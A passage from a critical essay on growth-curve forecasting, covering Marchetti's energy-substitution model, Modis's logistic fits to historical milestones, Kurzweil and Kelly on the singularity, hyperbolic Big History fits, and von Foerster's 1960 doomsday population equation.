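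Smil agrees with Marchetti that energy transitions are slow but disagrees that they follow a timetable nobody can influence. In his 2006 paper he writes that a new source needs decades to become important and that energy has no equivalent of Moore's law. He has also ruled out the long dominance of gas that the model forecast. In a 2015 book, reviewed in Resilience's *Energy at any cost?*, he called it "quite impossible" for gas to become as dominant in this century as wood and coal once were.

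Modis moved away from the model gradually. His 2009 article *Where Has the Energy Picture Gone Wrong?* was about the model's failure, and he returned to the subject in his 2012 chapter. There he wrote that coal had persisted at the expense of gas, and blamed Britain and the United States as well as China for being slow to give up coal. But he still treated the model's line as coal's natural path. He thought the widening gap between that line and actual coal use put pressure on the system, and that this pressure would probably come through environmentalists.

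Modis read nuclear power in the same way. Its share had risen faster than the line in the 1970s and then slowed, and in 2012 he took the slowdown as a return to the line. But a share that overshoots a rising line and then stops growing will eventually meet it, even if nothing is pulling it back. To support his reading, nuclear power's share would then have had to climb with the line, and it did not.

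In his later papers on energy, Modis calls the old model "unquestionably no longer valid". He now sees departures from it beginning in the mid-1960s, well before the 1979 report. By 2020 they had lasted some 55 years, over half the time a new source was supposed to need to win half the market, so it is hard to call them temporary.

Devezas and colleagues still tried to save the general idea. They called the flat shares "probably a transitory phenomenon" and suggested that Marchetti had misidentified the competitors. They counted oil and gas as one source and added energy efficiency as a competitor. If a fuel supplies 45% of the world's energy, and each unit of energy now supports 1.5 times as much economic output as in the base year, their method credits 30% to the fuel and 15% to efficiency. With this adjustment, the data after the 1970s again look like a substitution, with efficiency displacing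 fossil fuels.

Counting efficiency as a competitor to energy sources has some merit, because people did save energy instead of buying fuel. But this measure of efficiency depends on the choice of base year and on estimates of world economic output, which Modis considers unreliable. The way efficiency is counted also affects the forecasts. Devezas and colleagues found that renewables and nuclear power together would reach about 50% in 2075 if efficiency counted as a separate competitor, and about 74% if they used it only to correct the shares of the fossil fuels.

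Modis grouped the fuels differently. In his first new fit, to data up to 2017, he combined coal with oil and gas with hydroelectric power. In the second, to data up to 2020, he kept coal and oil together but separated gas from hydroelectric power. He gives environmental reasons for these choices but also says he was looking for combinations that would produce straight lines. If a forecaster can regroup the competitors until the lines are straight, straight lines are weak evidence of an underlying law.

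The two fits also gave very different forecasts for renewables other than hydroelectric power.

| Modis's forecast for renewables | Fit to data up to 2017 | Fit to data up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in 2025 | 1.6% | 10% |
| Share in 2050 | 5.4% | 28% |

Part of the change may have come from the oil company BP restating its data in different units. Even so, an energy source whose two constants were already settled should not increase by a factor of five or six in three years.

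Devezas and colleagues were right that the flat shares would not last, because renewables have since begun to take market share from coal and oil. But the shares have not returned to the lines Marchetti projected. The new sources are wind and solar, and gas and nuclear have not made the gains he expected.

### AIDS deaths and transport networks

Logistic forecasting did better with AIDS in the United States. When Modis was writing his first book, *Predictions* (1992), the disease was causing a growing share of American deaths each year, and some people feared for the survival of humanity. He fitted a logistic curve to that share, using data up to 1988. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths and nearly reached it by 1994. The actual share had leveled off close to this ceiling by 1995.

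This was a real forecast, and a harder one than a Fisher–Pry substitution. The shares of deaths from different causes must add up to 100%, but nobody expected AIDS to account for all deaths. Modis therefore had to estimate the ceiling from early data, a method the previous section showed to be unreliable, and he got it about right. One success does not show how often the method works, especially when the forecaster picks the example, but it does show that an early fit can be much more accurate than the alarmed predictions made around the same time.

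Modis's explanation is less convincing than his forecast. He believes that American society limited the disease through "subconscious collective concern". But epidemics also slow down for ordinary reasons, as people at risk change their behaviour, fewer become infected and, some years later, fewer die. The ceiling did not last, because the share of deaths fell after 1995 as treatment improved. Modis described this fall as a second, downward S-curve.

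At IIASA, Arnulf Grübler applied logistic curves to transport in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (1990). Canals, railways and roads each spread along an S-curve, and each later network expanded as the one before it stopped growing. Transport networks suit the method well because a country has a limited area and a second railway between the same two towns adds much less than the first. Grübler also had hindsight, since the main period of canal and railway building ended long before 1990 and the ceilings of those curves were already in the data.

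Italy built its railways in three waves, according to work by Marchetti that Modis cites. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve at the end of the first wave would probably have mistaken the network's size at that point for its final size.

### Whether technology as a whole has a market share

The method works best in cases like Fisher and Pry's steel furnaces. Steelmakers need furnaces before and after the change, the new type can take over nearly all the work of the old ones, and no third type appears halfway through. The forecaster then knows that the limit is 100% of the market and has to estimate only the speed and date of the change. Shares of world energy also add up to 100%, but changes in the competing energy sources and the conditions under which they competed made the forecasts wrong within about twenty years.

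Forecasters must estimate the ceiling when it isn't a known 100%, and Modis's fits to total world energy consumption show how much the resulting curve can change. Using data up to 2017, he placed the curve's midpoint in 1997, plus or minus three years, with 90% confidence. Using restated data up to 2020, he placed it in 2005, plus or minus six years, which is well outside the error range of the first estimate. The share of the curve already completed fell from 70% to 62%, even though the second dataset ended three years later.

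Technology as a whole is in this weaker position. The computing power that a dollar buys, the number of inventions and the overall rate of technical progress are not shares of anything, so they have no 100% ceiling that a forecaster could know in advance. The list of competitors also changes as new technologies arrive, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic said that their model cannot predict such arrivals. Modis therefore has to get the ceiling from somewhere else when he fits a logistic curve to the milestones of cosmic and human history, or forecasts the end of growth in chips and internet use.

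A completed substitution also doesn't limit performance. Once the basic oxygen furnace makes all the steel, its market share cannot grow, but engineers can still improve the furnace and steelmakers can still produce more. Cars kept getting faster and more numerous for decades after they replaced horses. Kurzweil's forecasts are about performance, so a critic cannot refute them by showing that market shares level off.

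The share of all useful work that machines do instead of people is one market share that bears directly on a singularity. Its ceiling is known to be 100%, and human labour is the competitor being replaced. A logistic curve might describe its growth quite well. But if this substitution ran to completion, machines would be doing all the work, including designing better machines, so the curve would level off at the point where I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion to be under way.

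## Modis's logistic fit to the milestones of cosmic and human history

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, fitted a logistic curve to change as a whole by measuring the time between turning points in cosmic and human history. He concluded that change had been fastest around 1990 and would now slow down. Kurzweil later used the same dates to argue that change keeps accelerating.

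### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Modis started with 20 milestones he and some colleagues had compiled in a brainstorming session. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he gathered thirteen lists, twelve of them by other people. One was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Others came from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate who wrote a list for him. Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself because the others included little from the twentieth century.

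The lists contain 302 dates and often disagree, for example putting the big bang anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Modis sorted the dates into clusters and took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28. These run from the big bang through the first flowering plants, the first stone tools and the invention of writing to the internet.

### How a gap becomes an amount of change

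Modis wanted to track complexity, by which he means roughly how hard a system is to describe. Nobody can measure the complexity of human society directly, so he inferred it from the spacing of the milestones. He defined

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

On this definition, a milestone is more important if it changes more, or if a longer calm follows it. He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. If I is their common importance and ΔT is the gap between one milestone and the next, the complexity that the first one adds is

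ΔC = I/ΔT

With I set to 1, the 50-year gap from 1900 to 1950 gives a jump of 0.02, and the 45-year gap from 1950 to 1995 gives 0.022. The last milestone has no jump yet, because the size of a jump depends on when the next milestone comes, so the 28 milestones give 27 jumps.

On an ordinary time axis, nearly all the growth would appear at the very end of the graph, so Modis plotted the jumps against milestone number instead of date. This changes what "exponential" means. If the jumps grow by a constant percentage per milestone, the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, and infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, and *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* analyses the series in that form.

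### The two fits

Modis fitted two curves to the jumps. One was an exponential. The other was the bell-shaped curve that describes growth per step along a logistic curve:

ΔC(x) = Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))]

M and a are again the ceiling and the steepness, x is the milestone number, and x₀ is the midpoint, where the jumps are largest. In the best fit, the midpoint is at milestone 27.89, which corresponds to about 1990.

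Modis compared the fits by their chi-square, the sum of the squared misses after each miss is divided by its data point's error bar. A good fit has a chi-square close to its degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of fitted constants. The logistic fit had a chi-square of 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom, and the exponential had 28.3 with 25. Modis reports these as confidence levels of 70% and 30%. Each percentage is the chance of a fit at least this poor if that curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right, so neither curve is ruled out. The difference of 8.1 between the chi-squares is better evidence for choosing between them. If the growth were exponential, there would be less than a 1% chance that one extra constant would improve the fit that much, assuming the error bars are correct.

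The fitted constants can be turned back into gaps and compared with the gaps between Modis's dates.

| Milestone | Date | Actual gap to the next | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 316 years | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution | 1777 | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics, cars, radio | 1900 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 | 29 | 42 |
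| Internet, human genome | 1995 | unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |

The exponential curve fits the Renaissance and the industrial revolution better, and the two curves fit 1900 about equally well. The logistic curve fits the gap after 1950 better. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, agrees that the fits are about equally good except at the most recent data point.

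Since the gaps start from the 1995 milestone, the forecasts that follow from the two curves are:

| Next milestones | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |

The 2002 paper counted from 2000, which gave 2038, 2083 and 2152 for the logistic fit, but Modis used the earlier dates in his later papers. On the exponential fit, each gap is a little under half as long as the one before, so all the gaps after 1995 add up to about 25 years and the series ends around 2020. Modis considered this absurd, because people then in middle age would live to see all the change that can ever happen, and he counted it as a common-sense argument for the logistic curve.

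The logistic curve is symmetric, so future gaps between milestones lengthen in the same way as past gaps shortened. Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life and has roughly another 15 billion years to go.

Modis also had theoretical reasons to expect a peak. In 2002 he cited the biologist Stuart Kauffman's argument that a network with too many links adapts poorly. In his later papers he relies on an analogy with a cup of coffee. Cream floating on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complex. If human history works the same way, its complexity must eventually fall. But the analogy is with a closed system moving toward equilibrium, whereas the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun, and Modis accepts that his milestones describe an open system. The analogy also doesn't show when the peak would come,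 so his claim that it falls in our lifetimes depends on the logistic fit alone.

### AI as the next milestone

Modis's 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* compared the forecasts with events. The exponential fit predicted three more milestones by then, but Modis saw none. He thought the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In the 2022 paper, he counted five missing milestones. He suggested teleportation or the creation of life as the milestone for 2078. He also noted that Boyer's list ended with two undated future events, the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans.

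Three years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) concluded that the next milestone had already arrived with the emergence of AI in 2023, which he ranks with the internet, the transistor and the printing press. He drops everything before the domestication of fire, leaving 14 milestones. Their dates come from a new collection of 128, drawn mainly from Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list by Modis and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones that he obtained from ChatGPT and then checked. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, and credits two of them with suggestions made after seeing the list.

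The new fit puts the midpoint at milestone 13.75 and the next two milestones in 2052 and 2092. A second fit, using only the 56 entries for events that appear at least twice in the collection, puts the midpoint at 13.71 and the next two milestones in 2050 and 2085. Modis thinks the milestone of the 2050s could combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He had earlier assigned two of these fields to 2033.

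In a May 2026 preprint, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis repeats the fit with the midpoint at 13.71 and again expects a milestone around 2050. Modis is more cautious here than in the earlier papers, describing the method as approximate and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

### How the 2002 forecast did

If AI counts as a milestone and 2023 is the right date, the gap after 1995 was 28 years. The logistic forecast of 38 years was closer, too long by a factor of 1.4, while the exponential forecast of 13 years was too short by a factor of 2.1. The exponential also failed in a more basic way, because it implied infinitely many milestones by about 2020, and Modis counts only one new milestone by 2023. This does not mean that Kurzweil's forecast failed, because his date is 2045.

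The 28-year gap is also shorter than the 45-year gap before it, so by Modis's own measure change was still speeding up. That alone is consistent with the logistic curve, but the curve put the next gap at 38 years, the shortest it allowed at any time. The jump Modis now assigns to the 1995 milestone is about a third larger than the peak of the bell curve he fitted in 2002.

The result depends heavily on the date chosen for AI. The two forecasts would have been off by the same ratio if the milestone had come around 2017, and any earlier date would have favoured the exponential. Modis describes the milestone as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", and big data and social media were widespread well before 2023. In his 2012 chapter, Modis doubted that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years, though an acquaintance thought it belonged on the list.

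### A peak that moves with the data

The strongest evidence against the logistic fit is that its peak has moved. The 2002 fit put the peak at about 1990. The 2025 fits put it about three-quarters of the way from the 1995 milestone to the 2023 milestone, or around 2015. Adding one milestone to the series moved the peak by about 25 years.

An appendix to the 2002 paper gives an earlier example. A reviewer had told Modis about Richard Coren's list of 13 evolutionary transitions, and Modis fitted the same curve to them.

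| Data | Last milestone | Fitted peak |
|---|---|---|
| Coren's 13 transitions | 1945 | about 1860 |
| Modis's 28 milestones | 1995 | about 1990 |
| Modis's 14 milestones | 2023 | about 2015 |

Modis thought the peak of 1860 agreed well with his own result, given how few transitions Coren had used, although he admitted that the agreement was partly luck. But in all three cases the peak comes less than a third of a step before the last milestone, wherever the list ends. Sandberg and colleagues found the same tendency in logistic fits generally. A forecaster who trusted the fit to Coren's list would have concluded that change had been slowing since 1860, before the telephone was invented.

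The ceiling, which is the fitted total of all past and future change, also rose. In the same units, it was 0.1375 in 2002 and between 0.185 and 0.195 in 2025, an increase of 34% to 41%. The shortest gap between milestones the curve allows fell from 38 years to about 26. If another milestone arrives in the 2030s, the peak will probably move again.

In his recent papers, Modis adds a possible cause for the peak. World population grew fastest in 1997, and when he plots population growth next to complexity, population growth leads by 23 to 25 years. He notes that a newborn takes about that long to grow up and start contributing, and suggests that slower population growth leads to less innovation a generation later, though he does not claim that the match proves this. The lead exists only in the new fit. In the 2002 fit, complexity peaked around 1990, seven years before population growth did.

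### The gap that decides the fit

Modis's two 2002 curves differ mainly between 1950 and 1995, so his case for a peak depends on how he chose, dated and weighted the milestones at those two dates.

The entries for 1950 and 1995 appear only in Modis's own list, one of thirteen in the 2002 paper. Sagan's calendar covers the twentieth century in one entry dated to the present, and the museum's list ends with the voyage of Columbus. The other lists therefore help show that milestones have become more closely spaced over billions of years, but provide almost no evidence of whether this trend has recently eased.

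The error bars at the same point are unreliable. For most milestones, Modis used the spread of dates within a cluster as the error. A cluster with only one entry has no spread, so he "arbitrarily" gave it the average error, citing the milestones of the last hundred years as examples. Doubling an error bar cuts that point's contribution to chi-square to a quarter, so the difference of 8.1 between the fits depends largely on an error that Modis did not measure. He also warns that his chi-square omits some sources of error, including the assumption that all milestones are equally important.

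Modis defends the assumption of equal importance by arguing that the greatest events must be roughly comparable, since each reshaped what came after. Rough comparability is not enough, because if the 1950 milestone was 1.6 times as important as the average, its jump lies on the exponential curve and the bend disappears. That much importance is quite possible, because the milestone combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the transistor, Sputnik, the Second World War and the Cold War. The 2002 paper states that when several events share a date, their importance adds up.

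The assumption also means that Modis's "complexity" reflects only how soon the next milestone followed. In the 2025 paper, he explains that the early arrival of AI makes the complexity of the internet milestone higher than he had forecast, even though nobody had learned anything new about the internet. The curve describes how often milestones occur, and it depends entirely on what people count as a milestone.

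The fit is sensitive to the choice of milestones. Kurzweil counts the personal computer as a separate milestone, 14 years before the World Wide Web. If it were added to Modis's list 14 years before his 1995 milestone, the gaps between milestones after 1900 would be 50, 31 and 14 years, compared with 61, 29 and 13 in the exponential fit. This one addition would have made the exponential fit well up to 1995, though the next milestone would then have had to come only six years later.

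Earlier data should also make a forecaster cautious about two similar gaps in a row. Modis's milestones for Greek democracy, the fall of Rome and the Renaissance are 997 and 901 years apart. Someone who applied his method in the sixteenth century could have concluded that change was close to its peak, but the next three gaps were 316, 123 and 50 years. In the 2002 paper, Modis himself divides cosmic history into seven phases, such as "Civilization" and "Scientific", and in each of them the rate of change rises and then levels off. He drew these curves by eye because there were too few points for a proper fit. By his account, the rate had levelled off and then risen again six times, but he expects the next step to be downwards because he takes the 45-year gap as his evidence that the large curve has passed its midpoint.

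### Whether the crowding is real

Kurzweil and Modis agree that milestones have come closer and closer together up to the present. Part of this pattern may come from how people choose and sort events.

Modis's sorting method makes the growth look smoother and more regular than the 302 dates do. He used time buckets that get longer towards the past, and chose their lengths so that each would contain one cluster. Suppose the buckets run from 100 to 200 years ago, from 200 to 400 and from 400 to 800. Taking one milestone from the middle of each gives ages of 150, 300 and 600 years, so the gaps double because the bucket lengths do. Modis did not invent the crowding of milestones towards the present, since he chose the buckets after seeing clusters on ordinary time scales that suggested this pattern.

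Modis himself raised a more serious problem in an "afterthought" to his 2012 chapter. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and fewer events stay in society's memory as time passes. He wrote that this alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern, and that there may have been no acceleration at all.

In 2025 Modis replied to his own objection, arguing that the most important events are likely to be remembered even over 700,000 years. He adds that the forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important. This is a fair defence of the recent dates, but if six milestones decide the forecast, earlier history adds almost nothing to it, and one doubtful gap among the six matters a great deal. The reply also does not address the opposite error, that people may overrate recent events.

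The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a broader objection before Modis's paper or Kurzweil's book appeared. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2001) asks whether Kurzweil is "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wants. He writes that a pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and prove that space exploration is winding down. He also gives a list that implies a singularity in the past. The American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights movement and the campaigns of the 1960s look like an accelerating expansion of moral concern, which would have reached its climax in about 1969.

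Lanier accepts that many of these trends were real. He thinks history contains many separate bursts of exponential growth, each of which eventually stops. He suggests that dinosaurs, for example, grew larger in a kind of arms race until that race ended and others replaced it. His objection also applies to Modis, because milestones can be chosen to show a peak as well as acceleration.

Kurzweil answers the charge that the milestones were chosen selectively by pointing to the number of lists. His 2005 book plots fifteen of them together, and all show the same acceleration. He took the data from Modis, and he also plots Modis's 28 canonical milestones as a version with the noise removed. But Modis wrote in 2012 that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent, and that one was a class assignment posted on the internet by a biology professor. More lists also can't correct an error that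 all of them share. Every author looked back from the late twentieth century, and several of the lists cover only the evolution of primates and humans, which fills the recent end of the scale with events. ChatGPT's list, which Modis added later, has a similar weakness, since a language model learns from existing histories.

### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

Even if the crowding is real, it may not point to any particular date. Kurzweil's chart of key events plots how many years ago each event happened against how many years passed before the next, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, but the line stops about 30 years before Kurzweil's book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who mostly agreed with Kurzweil, extended the line. The extension implied that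 major inventions should already have been arriving about a week apart, and Drum asked why the singularity was still 40 years away.

The writer Kevin Kelly developed this into a general argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from The Technium. He points out that a chart that counts time backwards from the present will always show the singularity happening now. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, so the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer.

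For example, if events happened 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, each gap is half the time from the earlier event to today, and the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's scales. Extending the line makes the gaps shrink to zero at the date from which the chart counts back, which the person drawing the chart chooses.

Modis's dates largely support Kelly's argument. For the milestones from writing to 1950, the gap to the next milestone is between 41% and 90% of the time remaining until 2000. In a chart drawn in 1800, using only the milestones known by then, the gap is between 45% and 93% of the time remaining until 1800. The two charts look similar because moving the present by two centuries hardly changes the age of events from thousands of years ago, but they point to singularities 200 years apart.

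Kurzweil agrees that nobody should extend the line, as he told Drum by email and repeated in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006). He writes that a logarithmic time scale that counts back from today cannot continue into the future, and that the chart shows only that evolution and technology accelerated in the past. A forecaster may extend a straight line only on an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that the trend will not saturate.

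Kurzweil also disputes the idea that the singularity is a mirage. He agrees that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but says its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes looked the same on a logarithmic chart but changed the world. He compares the singularity to the horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past even though the density there is finite.

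This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that exponential growth can never lead to anything special. But it means the milestones can't be used to date the singularity, even though the chart in Kurzweil's book is titled "Countdown to Singularity", so his date has to rest on computing power alone.

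## Hyperbolic fits and the end of hyperbolic population growth

Kurzweil refuses to extend the line of milestones to a date, but other researchers, who work in Big History, have done so. Big History treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one subject. These researchers fit the pace of milestones with a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. World population once followed the same kind of curve, which would reach infinity in November 2026.

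### A pace that rises as the time left shrinks

Let y be the number of milestones per year, and t* the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Then

y = C/(t* − t)

where C is a constant. The pace doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the table below, C is 2. The exponential has the same pace as the hyperbola at the first two dates, so it doubles every 500 years.

| Years left until t* | Hyperbolic: milestones per century | Exponential: milestones per century |
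|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.80 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.80 |

Modis's exponential fit also has this form in calendar time.

### Fits to two lists

In 2003 Alexander Panov, a physicist at Lomonosov Moscow State University, presented his own list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc around 1990. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and to Modis's, choosing for each the t* that gave the closest fit.

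| List | Fitted pace (milestones per year) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054/(2029 − t) | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886/(2027 − t) | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. Korotayev also let the exponent of (t* − t) vary and got values of 1.003 and 1.01, very close to the exponent of 1 in a pure hyperbola.

These fits are less impressive than they look. In Modis's list, the gap to the next milestone ranges from 34% to 75% of the time left until 2029, whereas on the fitted curve it is 49%. Errors of that size hardly lower R², because the data cover eight powers of ten. A made-up list over the same range, with each gap a random share of the remaining time between 30% and 80%, would typically have an R² of about 0.998.

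Korotayev gives a similar warning about another of his fits, a hyperbola for the epochs after the big bang, when change was slowing down. He calls its R² of 0.999996 "too good". Most of those epochs lasted far longer than everything before them combined, so the length of an epoch nearly equals the time since the big bang, and the curve follows from the definitions whatever the data are.

The dates are also less certain than the R² suggests. In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) refitted both lists with a model in which new milestones come from combining earlier ones. Each milestone multiplies the pace by a constant factor, about 1.7 for Modis's list and 1.8 for Panov's. They estimated t* at 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's list and 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's.

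The second date is wrong because Modis counted his milestones back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted them back from 2020. This makes every milestone 20 years too late, moving the internet, for example, from 1995 to 2015. Correcting the mistake changes t* to 2038. Two ways of fitting the same two lists therefore give dates from 2016 to 2038.

Bellina and colleagues also argue that the infinity results from treating time as continuous. When they move in steps from one milestone to the next, the next two come (after the same correction) in 2025, close to Modis's date of 2023 for AI, and in 2045, which is later than t*. But each gap in this calculation is about two-thirds of the one before, so the gaps still add up to a finite time, and the infinity only moves to around 2083. It disappears if the model advances in steps of fixed length, such as a year.

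Korotayev's equation for Modis's list of milestones is already failing. Starting from 1995, it implies further milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts only one.

### Whether the two lists are independent evidence

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones until he found almost the same curve in both lists. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, using different sources and without knowing about each other. As evidence that the lists are independent, Korotayev points to the period between the Cambrian explosion, when most animal groups appeared, and the first modern humans. Modis's milestones from that period include the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, which are not on Panov's list.

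However, that period has almost no influence on t*. Moving t* by 20 years changes the interval between a milestone five million years ago and t* by only four parts in a million. The date depends on recent milestones, which are much alike in the two lists. Both include the beginning of farming, the first writing, the age of the Greek philosophers, the end of the Roman Empire, the printing press, industrialisation, the middle of the twentieth century and the early 1990s. The clearest difference is that Modis has a milestone in 1900, while Panov has none between the 1830s and 1950.

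Two people who learned the same division of history into periods will tend to choose the same turning points, even if they never meet. These two lists were also made within about a year of each other, so Kelly's objection that such charts always point to the chart-maker's own time applies equally to both. Their agreement is decent evidence that the general crowding of milestones doesn't come from one person's taste, but it adds very little support for a date in the late 2020s.

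### The doomsday equation

Population is a better test of hyperbolic growth because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois.

The paper starts from the logistic curve, on which competition for food and space slows growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its growth rate could rise with its size. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to the population N:

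dN/dt = bN²

Here b is a constant. Dividing by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, b, every year. When 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite.

They fitted a slightly more general version to 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

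The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gives the date an error of five and a half years either way. Time magazine noted when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the equation with him. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it, and he thought that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt. Von Foerster's paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population steady, and estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

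So the authors can't be blamed for believing in doomsday. Their formula is still a good test of how far to trust a hyperbola that has fitted the data for centuries. The current population in the table below comes from the UN (2024).

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | about 6 billion | 3.8% |
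| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion | 42% |

By 2024 the formula overestimated the population by a factor of nine. Between 2020 and 2023 the population grew by about 75 million people a year, or just under 1%. On 13 November 2026, the predicted date, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

The hyperbolic formula still seemed to fit world population long after growth had stopped following it. According to LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2.2% a year, a rate the formula did not predict until about 1982. Population was therefore ahead of the curve when its growth rate began to fall, and the curve took decades to catch up. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in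 1994, halfway between the original paper and its predicted doomsday, although others think the curve had caught up a year earlier. Someone who checked only the total population would have noticed the slowdown about 25 years later than someone who checked the growth rate.

### Why population left the curve

As countries grew richer, more children survived, more girls went to school, and couples chose to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). That is about the cut von Foerster and his co-authors asked for, though population is still growing because people live longer and many are young.

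The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

Critics of singularity forecasts can fairly count hyperbolic population growth as a case of explosive growth that ended. But it did not end because the world ran out of food or space, as the logistic curve assumes. Birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was plentiful. A forecaster who tried to date the slowdown from an estimate of how many people the Earth can support would have put it far too late. Marchetti's estimate, for example, was about a trillion people, a hundred times the peak that the UN expects.

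World population totals up to 1958 gave no sign of the coming slowdown, but there was evidence of it in birth rates, which had fallen a long way in western Europe and North America by the 1930s, before the postwar baby boom partly reversed the decline. Von Foerster and his co-authors deliberately used world totals to avoid the effects of migration and local fluctuations. This gave them a smoother curve but hid the countries where the feedback behind hyperbolic growth had already weakened.

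The hyperbolic formula still fails when it is fitted to more data. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020 and found that it reaches infinity in 2084, with an error of 0.6 years. The UN expects population to peak at about that time. The fit also implies that the world should be adding about 120 million people a year, well above the actual 75 million. The 0.6-year error measures only the scatter of the data around the curve and assumes that population still follows a hyperbola.

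### The date as an inflection point

Korotayev uses the population case to interpret the milestones. In *The Singularity in Big History*, he and LePoire read t* as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows for a long time. Korotayev doesn't expect infinitely fast change in the late 2020s.

Korotayev argues that population and the pace of milestones are probably two aspects of one process, because both followed the same formula with almost the same t*. Population began to depart from its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, some fifty years before t*. He concludes that the pace of milestones has probably begun to slow as well, and cites studies of slowing innovation and economic growth.

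The link between the population and milestone curves makes some sense. If every person is equally likely to contribute to a breakthrough, twice as many people will produce milestones twice as often. Dividing Korotayev's population formula by his formula for Panov's list gives one milestone per 114 billion person-years. But the milestone curve goes back four billion years, and there were no people for nearly all of that time, so population can't explain most of it. Korotayev thinks the close match between the dates is largely coincidence.

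Bellina and colleagues object that the hyperbolic curve describes the total for population but only the pace for milestones, whose total rises much more slowly. When the time left before the singularity shrinks to a tenth, population grows tenfold, but Modis's list gains only three or four milestones. This doesn't refute Korotayev, who compares population with the pace of milestones, but it means the matching formulas are not enough to show a common cause.

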